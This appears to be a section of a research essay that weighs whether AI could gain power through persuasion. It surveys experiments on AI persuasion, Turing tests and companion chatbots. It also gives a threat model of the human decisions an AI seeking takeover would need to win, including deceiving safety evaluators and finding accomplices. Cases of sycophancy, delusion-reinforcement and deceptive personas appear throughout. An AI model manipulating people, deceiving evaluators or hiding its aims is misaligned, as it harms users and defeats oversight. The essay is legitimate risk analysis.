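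In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a self-improving AI could use the skills it has to acquire others, including empathy and political judgement. If so, it wouldn't have to stay socially awkward. Bostrom also warns that imagining a superintelligence as a humanlike character leads to unfounded conclusions about what it can do. The awkward genius and the demagogue are both characters of this kind.

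Yudkowsky and Soares make the more basic point that charisma comes from processes in the brain, as book learning does, even if charismatic people don't know how they do it. They use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's ability to move a crowd as well as an engineer's ability to build a rocket.

Social skill is a cognitive ability, so a machine could in principle have it. But some of a person's influence comes from outside the brain, such as a general's rank or an heir's famous name. If *Charisma disenchanted* is right that charismatic authority comes mostly from the followers' recognition, a program with all the skills of a great orator might still fail to influence an audience that refused to follow a machine.

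The argument also leaves open when a machine would acquire social skill. Long division and recognising a friend's face both happen in the brain, but computers could divide decades before they could reliably recognise faces. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but this needn't be true of programs that learn differently from human brains. Bostrom's argument applies to an AI that can already improve itself and can tell whether its social skills are getting better. An AI might try to take over before reaching that point, or without ever needing to reach it.

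### Emotional-intelligence tests

Language models already score higher than most people on written tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model took each test ten times. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your next meeting. You choose from five responses, which range from listening until he calms down to telling him that the meeting is extremely important. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies.

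Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole result, although several of the tests are available online and the models could have seen some of the questions during training. The models scored 86%, against 56% for people, on a test whose questions Schlegel and colleagues couldn't print because of copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people who took both versions found the new ones about as hard overall as the originals.

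The human scores came mostly from students, university staff and online workers, so the models outscored ordinary people, not diplomats or confidence tricksters. The questions also make the task easier by describing the situation in words. A real colleague might hide his distress, and someone would have to notice it in his face or voice. One of the tests has a section on recognising emotions from such cues, but Schlegel and colleagues left it out. They do cite research in which software recognised emotions from video and sound about as accurately as people, so the omission may matter less than it seems.

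A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a model would act on what it knows. Claudius would probably have done well on a written test about pushy customers, but it had trouble when real customers kept pushing. Schlegel and colleagues add that most research of this kind uses single questions, and that nobody yet knows how well models use what they have learned about a person over a long conversation.

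### Passing for human

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. In the standard version, an interrogator converses by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. If interrogators can't tell the difference, they will choose the machine about half the time.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 of these games, each up to five minutes long, with students and paid online participants. They told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and also gave some models a persona to adopt. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

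| AI system | Given a persona? | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

When given a persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human to interrogators more often than the real people did. Extra time didn't help the interrogators much. In a second experiment with 15-minute conversations, they chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

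The most successful persona in these games was a young, rather introverted person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture. It was closer to an awkward nerd than a demagogue, and it didn't need to be admired to win. Interrogators mostly made small talk. Few tried the tactics associated with the most accurate verdicts, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. A model that can pass in these conditions could probably fool a stranger briefly, but Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more would better show how well it can sustain a deception.

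Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did much worse than a real person. Bergen concluded that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. This is a social weakness, because a skilled impostor has to choose the right character without help.

A later experiment suggests that newer models are better at this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish and asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions. Its instructions were to hesitate, forget details and be a little inconsistent, and to avoid lists, textbook-like answers and "continual friendly validation". These are good guesses about what gives a chatbot away. In 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

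With so few games, the model would have failed only if the judges had been right about twice as often as they were wrong. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, which may have helped it. But in 23 cases, judges said they had recognised the human by the use of colloquial Finnish, and they were right in only two. That is hard to put down to chance or to the length of the answers. The judges were treating colloquial Finnish as a weakness of the model when it no longer was.

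Models have done worse in other tests. In Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), *A Rigorous Turing Test*, which tried to follow Turing's instructions more exactly, only one participant mistook the language model, the older GPT-4, for a person. Segersven and Henttonen also describe a test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a model. Far more people have written about being in love than about a particular kind of fear on a rock face, so models may be weakest in small communities whose members learn things they rarely write down.

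### Companions and delusions

People may not care about a model that passes for human, but many do feel close to chatbots they know are machines. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion. Most of these relationships don't sound intense. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship medium than high or low, although almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly.

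Those who used AI as a friend were also lonelier, but the survey can't show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier. In an experiment on AI use in general, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help that they would otherwise have got from AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so an AI can apparently affect people's social lives without acting as their friend.

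Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had recently used AI for social or emotional purposes, a broad category that includes entertainment. According to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 31% of this group considered their chatbot a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% wouldn't miss it at all. In Zimmermann's *New Youth Research Identifies Signs of AI Dependency*, 80% of Americans aged 9 to 17 said that a month without AI wouldn't be hard, but 42% of daily users said it would. Some of those daily users may have been thinking of help with homework rather than companionship.

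A small minority of users are much more attached. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users who protested often described losing a friend or a partner, and OpenAI restored it. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people.

Some chatbot users have developed delusions. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness who spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical theory. ChatGPT assured him that the theory was real and could break the codes that protect the internet, and he contacted government agencies to warn them. He stopped believing it after he asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him the theory was almost certainly not real.

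CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from an association of Californian school boards, mentions a more violent case, in which an AI companion encouraged a 19-year-old to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. But he had begun planning the attack before he started using the chatbot.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The figure shows how many vulnerable people a popular AI can reach. It doesn't measure how often chatbots cause delusions, because many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

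### Why attachment isn't obedience

Followers do things because their leader asks, and often give something up to do them. Most chatbots largely follow their users instead. The user chooses the subject and sometimes the chatbot's name and personality, and the chatbot goes along. In the Elon survey, 28% of these users had told their chatbot how to treat them, and 35% said it sometimes agreed with them too much. Even in the delusion cases, the chatbot mostly encouraged ideas the user had brought to it. People can be very attached to something that never asks them for anything, such as a house or a character in a novel.

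A leader's followers also act together. Each chatbot user has a separate relationship with the chatbot, and even a million of these relationships are not a movement. GPT-4o's admirers did organise, apparently without any request from GPT-4o, and kept it available for about six more months, but they had no power over OpenAI except as customers.

Attachment could still make people more likely to obey an AI. In the Elon survey, 46% trusted AI's information and advice a lot or completely, and 11% had used it to explore how to vote. A companion that asked for favours would have an advantage over a stranger. In the discussion under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one commenter imagines a likeable AI with several talented people attached to it, who get it access to a politician or discredit its opponents. Such an AI would mainly bring together people who were already dissatisfied, so it wouldn't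 have to be a mastermind.

The same commenter doubts that today's chatbots attract the right people. The most useful helpers would be security experts and engineers, many of them young men, but most of the people the commenter had seen fall in love with an AI were older and female. This is only one person's impression, but it points to a real difficulty for the AI. It would need the devotion of people with useful skills or access, and it could have millions of admirers who have neither.

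### Why social skill might develop late

One reason to expect AI to master influence over people later than mathematics or programming is evolutionary. Another commenter in the same discussion argues that persuasion has affected people's chances of having children for a very long time, while mathematical ability has mattered much less. Evolution would then have made people very good at persuading others, and presumably also at resisting persuasion, so an AI would have a high standard to beat.

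Evolution spent a long time on sight and speech as well as social skills, and machines can now recognise faces and hold conversations. An AI that learns from human writing gets much of what evolution and culture produced without repeating the process. People also evolved to influence others face to face, in small groups whose members would meet again. Evolution did not prepare them as well for writing to a million strangers, and in text experiments AI systems have already been more persuasive than human experts. The long evolution of human social skills is therefore a better reason to think an AI might struggle to lead a small group in person than to think it might struggle online.

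Slow feedback is a more serious obstacle. A computer can check a program within seconds, but an AI trying to win over a government minister might wait a year to find out whether the minister is really loyal. Suppose a chatbot tries two ways of asking for a donation on 10,000 people each, and 5% give after the first and 6% after the second. If both worked equally well, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 trials, so the AI learns overnight that the second is probably better. If it tries two approaches on ten ministers each, and wins over five with one and six with the other, then after a year it still has almost no evidence about which works better.

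An AI could practise on simulated people. One commenter suggests testing different arguments on an accurate simulation of someone and using whichever works best. This could work for ordinary customers, since an AI can check its simulations against thousands of real customers. But a simulated minister would be only as accurate as the AI's knowledge of the real one, and the AI might learn arguments that work only because the simulation is wrong.

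Quick feedback can also teach a model the wrong skill. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Flattery can please people briefly without changing what they do later. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval may therefore get systems that are very good at being liked but much less good at getting people to do something difficult.

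An AI also has no body, rank or shared history. A commenter points out that the same words have different effects when they come from a big, frightening man, a small child or an AI. Cult leaders such as Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as argument. An AI can make up for some of this with a convincing voice and video, or by working through a charismatic person. It could gain authority by writing in an official's name, and it might have real authority if people had already put it in charge of something. It can also build a history with someone through months of conversation. In the Elon survey, 39% had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people.

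An AI would find it harder to share a risk. A comrade who has gone to prison for a cause has proved his commitment in a way that a program can't easily match, and people deciding whether to risk their own lives may want such proof. That could make it difficult for an AI to lead a rebellion, though it wouldn't matter if the AI were only asking a help desk for a password.

### Uneven social skill

An AI with uneven social skill is more plausible than either an awkward genius or a master manipulator. Existing systems already look like this. GPT-4.5 could pass for a shy young person but needed someone to suggest the character. Luna, the AI shop manager, hired two people by phone and then let one of them come late to most shifts for months. AI systems now mostly have the social skills they could learn from text or from many short conversations, such as comforting people or sounding human. They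 seem weaker at refusing requests and at managing people over a long period.

In people, these skills tend to develop together, because a child who is learning to make friends also has to learn when to say no. An AI's skills depend more on what its developers trained it to do, and training a model to be helpful can make it better at pleasing people and worse at resisting them. The gaps can also close quickly. Vendo, a later agent from the firm behind Claudius's shop, rejected a letter that journalists had forged to trick it. Someone who has talked an AI into a discount therefore has little reason to assume they would recognise it as an AI on the phone, or get the same discount from the next version.

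## How persuasive are AI systems in experiments and in the world?

In written conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. There is little evidence that they change many minds outside experiments. People in an experiment have agreed to listen, whereas an AI trying to gain power would often need to influence people who had not.

### The evidence up to 2025

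Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. To put the results on one scale, it expressed each difference in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

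That average covered very different experiments. Of the twelve comparisons in the seven studies, five used versions of GPT-3, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. The choice of model, the format and the topic together seemed to explain most of it, but with only twelve comparisons, a good fit can easily occur by chance.

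Newer models, tested in live conversation, did better. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human persuaders who were paid for success, both when it told the truth and when it deceived people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. One conversation moved opinions by around ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). That was 41% to 52% more than a single fixed message, depending on the model.

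### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of this settled whether AI could out-persuade skilled people who badly wanted to win. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, all preregistered, meaning the plans were filed before data collection. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or with one of 295 human persuaders. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI or a human.

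The first three experiments used ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, raise the state pension age, or return the Parthenon Marbles. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference in ratings between the people who talked to that persuader and the control group.

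Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public. Others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament or competed at world debating championships. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers, who approach strangers on behalf of causes and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The experts had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000 bonuses and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. The canvassers received the issues a week in advance, and the debaters held about an hour and a half of practice conversations with real participants.

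The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. The total shift of nearly 13 points would take someone from mild opposition, at 45, to mild support, at 58, but it would not win over someone strongly opposed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the AI's lead over both the debaters and the canvassers at about five points.

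The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The debaters still lost. They drew level only with an AI that the researchers had slowed to human speed and limited to messages as short as the debaters' own, with targets of 92 seconds and 51 words per reply.

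Keeping the AI to 51 words took some arithmetic, because the models did not follow the length instruction reliably. Each day the researchers set a new target:

target for the remaining messages = (51 − share of conversations completed × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of conversations completed)

If a model had averaged 60 words per message in the first half of the conversations, its target for the second half was 42. The AI's messages therefore matched the debaters' in average length, though individual messages could be longer or shorter.

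### Donations of up to a pound

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, usually for about ten minutes, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the June version of the paper, the AI increased the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group, nearly three times the canvassers' increase of 6.4 pence. In the revised November version, the AI's increase was more than three times the canvassers'.

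The sums in the experiment were tiny, whereas AppcoUK's real donors gave about £36 each on average. Few people think hard about giving away part of a bonus they have just received. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the paper therefore overstates its result. The experiment also left out much of a canvasser's usual job, which begins with getting a stranger to stop and listen.

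The effects faded too. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had also shrunk greatly. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. However, Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

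### Did the AI win by being charming?

The AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information, faster. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limits on speed and length, and about 12 with them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims made by each kind of persuader, human or AI, accounted for 89% of the differences in their average persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders. The AI's estimated advantage was 0.9 points, with a margin of error running from -1.1 to 3.0.

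A person has to remember a fact, decide how to use it and type it out, while an AI can produce a paragraph of facts in seconds. The experiment probably widened this gap, because nobody could copy and paste and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for an answer. A real campaigner with a file of prepared replies would be faster.

The participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. The limits on speed and length made the AI seem 7.5 points more human, but less persuasive. Ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much participants felt they had learned fell the most, by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt fell by roughly half as much.

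These results don't rule out charm, because warmth fell along with everything else. The researchers changed speed and length together, which also changed the number of claims, so they can't say what each contributed. A long, well-informed answer may also make people feel that someone has taken their question seriously. The earlier experiments on 19 models give some independent support for the importance of facts. Simon reports that models that used more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background, which a master manipulator is supposed to be good at, did little.

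The researchers counted checkable claims whether or not they were true, so a model that made more of them wasn't necessarily more accurate. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

The donations are harder to explain by facts alone. Earlier research found that conversations full of information changed people's opinions more than they moved people to take political action. In the donation experiment, participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They may have given partly because they liked the AI, although they may have felt warmly towards it because it had already persuaded them to give.

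An AI may also be more persuasive when people know it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

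The reason seems to be that people think an AI can't change its mind. Many told the researchers that a chatbot has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to persuade it. People apparently find it easier to give up a view they haven't defended. This kind of influence is nearly the opposite of charisma, because it comes from people not regarding the AI as a person.

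This explanation can't account for AI beating the debaters and canvassers, because participants in those experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. It may also matter less for serious subjects. Someone who sees no point in arguing with a chatbot may go along with what it says about morning exercise, but can end the conversation if the subject is abortion.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

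In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its owner has secretly told it to change their minds. An AI company, or an AI acting for itself, might try something close to this.

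The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice conversations and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group of 1,422, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups, with 632 people, also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

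The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
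| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

One standard deviation was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 64% of it, and a shift of 0.034 would move them ahead of about 51%. The change of one percentage point in support for the payments was too small to distinguish from no change.

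### Why did it do so little?

To be persuaded, people have to receive a message and then accept it, as *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out. An ordinary experiment guarantees that participants receive the message, but Velez's chatbot had trouble with both steps.

Many of the chatbot's users never received its message about basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the service, and by the end 60% had seen basic income mentioned at least once. Most people were asking about other things, and even with these additions the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

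To estimate the effect on people the message did reach, the researchers divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who met at least one argument for the chatbot's side, which was 51 percentage points:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people who never saw the argument, which seems reasonable. The result is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. So the argument's not reaching people explains only a small part of the gap.

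The arguments were also weak, because a sentence or two in a conversation about household bills can't contain many facts. The models tried to persuade the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion in 2.4 times as many conversations as the bottom third, but these users were no more persuaded. The same two models were much more persuasive when Velez and colleagues gave other people a single open conversation with one of them about basic income. Attitudes moved by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

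Timing probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, though the researchers warn against treating that comparison as causal. They cancelled a later survey that would have shown how long the overt effect lasted. If it faded as much as the AI's effect on British policy questions did, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05, not far above the covert effect of 0.034. This is only a rough estimate because the two experiments covered different subjects and countries, but the lasting effect of a single argument may be much smaller than its immediate effect.

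A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but users might object. Even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and they said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they used it as much as the other groups did during the eight weeks, and trusted it just as much. A cruder example came in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed at once. Outsiders can also check for a more careful campaign by sending a chatbot the same questions at intervals and comparing the replies.

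The experiment may have understated how well covert persuasion would work elsewhere, because participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, and the researchers had not trained the models specifically to persuade. It may also have overstated the effect, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and picked a subject on which opinions should be easy to change.

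### Campaign chatbots

Political campaigns also have difficulty getting people's attention. In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of them used AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day, but most people it contacts don't answer. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters answered, according to Tadepalli, who cites CBS.

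Other figures are mostly in the same range. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that a group supporting Chris Taylor in the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election sent messages from a "virtual assistant" to more than 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) reports that a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, claims 5–10% of people respond. But he also says the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. Both could be true if the firm texted the same people several times.

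A rough calculation shows how much low reply rates limit a persuasive chatbot. Suppose it texts a million voters, 1.7% reply, and talking to it changes the votes of 21% of those who do, the same as the shift on basic income after one overt conversation. It would gain about 3,600 votes, or about 700 if only a fifth of those who reply stay long enough to hear a real argument. If all million listened, it would gain 210,000. Real votes are surely harder to change than survey answers about basic income, so even the smaller figures are probably too high.

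Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The text itself costs almost nothing, so most of the expense must be in getting people to read it.

In experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, conversations with an AI changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements did, according to Simon. But voters don't often start such conversations. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues quote. Those shares could grow as people use AI for more of their decisions.

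### The midterm results and foreign propaganda

Tadepalli also looks for the effects of AI in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, they should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

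This is weak evidence. Polls in October would already have counted the voters whom the advertisements won over in September, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Advertisements are also fixed messages, whereas AI's advantage in experiments comes from conversation. The response rates are better evidence about campaign chatbots than the election results are.

The record of foreign propaganda is similar. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT to spread political messages. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that a group called the Midas Project found arguing for letting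 Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind but offers no measurement.

The report on the five operations is old, and the models those groups used were much weaker than today's. It also covers only groups that OpenAI caught, so it can't rule out that a skilful operation succeeded without being noticed. It does show that several governments' propagandists had access to a fluent language model and still couldn't get an audience.

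### The Reddit experiment

AI did much better in one trial outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, and used GPT-4o to write the comments. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. In a test by OpenAI, contractors who only read and rated the same model's arguments had put it at about the 78th percentile.

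The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and some may have confided in or been moved by people who did not exist. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so it never got the scrutiny that a published result would get, and outsiders know less about how the researchers reached their figures.

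Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because an AI trying to take over would also lie. That is a fair point, since researchers who follow the usual rules forbid their models to invent a tragic past and so may underestimate what the models could do. The false identities also suggest an explanation for the comments' persuasiveness other than the number of facts. A reader who believes a comment comes from a rape victim may be persuaded by the supposed experience behind it, and may feel unable to argue.

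But the AI did not have to do the hardest part, getting people to listen, because the forum's users had asked strangers to change their minds and had promised to read the replies with some care. The experiment is good evidence that AI can persuade willing, unpaid readers. It is much weaker evidence about people who are busy, suspicious or uninterested, like most of the voters who ignored the campaign chatbots.

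### How good are today's systems overall?

Linch puts AI's current persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and that of the median professional, such as an ordinary salesperson or diplomat. This estimate places AI below both superhuman persuasion and the level of the best humans. Linch's examples of the best humans are Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in political conversations.

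This estimate is lower than the experiments alone would suggest, for two reasons. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, holding a crowd's attention and inventing ideologies, none of which the experiments tested. Linch also gives more weight to the general impression that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world than to a few artificial experiments. However, Linch suspects that experiments don't bring out everything the models can do. Linch is moderately unsure of this judgement and says that people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or hacking.

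The estimate is harder to interpret because it combines skill with opportunity. Weak effects in the world could mean that AI systems are mediocre persuaders, or that they are excellent persuaders but few people have asked them to persuade and even fewer have listened. The experiments with debaters and canvassers favour the second explanation for short written arguments. Getting a hearing is part of a salesperson's skill, but it may be less of an obstacle for an AI that hundreds of millions of people already consult every week, provided they bring up the relevant subject.

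Today's AI systems don't meet the standard for superhuman persuasion, which requires them to be clearly better than the best human persuaders both inside and outside the laboratory. They have beaten world-class debaters at persuading strangers about public policy through typed arguments, but a demagogue's work is mostly of other kinds.

### Long relationships, high stakes and an AI's own aims

Most of these experiments consist of one conversation between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not extend to human persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, so a village doctor might be much more persuasive than an AI about vaccines. Trust could also help an AI that people had known for years, and some users are already attached to chatbots as companions. In Velez's experiment, the longest of these, people used a chatbot for twelve weeks, and their trust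 in it rose slightly over the first four. The chatbot's covert arguments seemed to have more effect on people who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the rest), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The stakes were also low. The most that anyone gave up was a pound, and changing a survey answer has no real consequences. An AI seeking power might need someone to hand over a password, hide something from an employer or break the law. People might agree to these things less often than they change their opinion of the pension age, and they would have far more reason to reconsider afterwards. No ethics committee would let researchers test this by persuading people to commit real crimes.

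Researchers also told the AI systems what to argue and assigned them people at random. An AI with its own plan could choose whom to approach, wait until that person was angry or in debt, and offer money along with its arguments. But it would have to hide its aims for as long as the plan lasted, and the person could ask a friend or another company's AI for a second opinion at any time.

These randomized experiments are designed to measure average effects, which can hide a few large ones. An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that 49 people in 50 didn't move and the fiftieth moved by 1.7 standard deviations, enough to go from opposing a policy to supporting it. The difference might not matter to a campaign trying to win an election, but an AI looking for a single accomplice would do much better in the second case.

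## Which steps would still need people to be won over?

An AI that never tried to charm anyone would still depend on people to give it access, judge whether it is safe, keep its hardware working and leave it switched on. While nothing seems wrong, people usually make these decisions for ordinary reasons such as cost and convenience. Once they suspect the AI, it has to win them over or manage without them.

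The table uses the five levels of social demand to rate the decisions that remain when an AI tries to gain power through money, intrusion, machine replacements or a handover. Level 1 requires no cooperation, level 2 ordinary business, level 3 briefly deceiving strangers, level 4 winning over a few well-placed people, and level 5 leading a mass following. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Human decision | Routes that depend on it | Level if nobody is suspicious | Level if people are suspicious |
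|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI access to accounts, data or networks | Money, machines, handover | 2 | 4 |
| Approving its use in an important job | Machines, handover | 2 | 4 |
| Trusting a finding that it is safe | Machines, handover | 3, but for months | 4 |
| Holding money or an office on its behalf | Money, machines | 2 for money, 4 for an office | 4 |
| Building, supplying and repairing hardware | All four | 2 | 4 or 5 |
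| Leaving it switched on | All four | 1 | 4 or 5 |

People often give an AI access without the AI having to persuade them. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He said leading models would "very soon" be on every classified and unclassified network in his department, according to the forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*.

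A safety finding affects several of the other decisions. The official who approves an AI for a new job and the manager who leaves it running may both be relying on the same test report. If the report is wrong, the evaluators have already convinced both of them that the AI is safe, so the AI doesn't have to. As in Bostrom's scenario, deceiving the evaluators would take months but wouldn't require charm.

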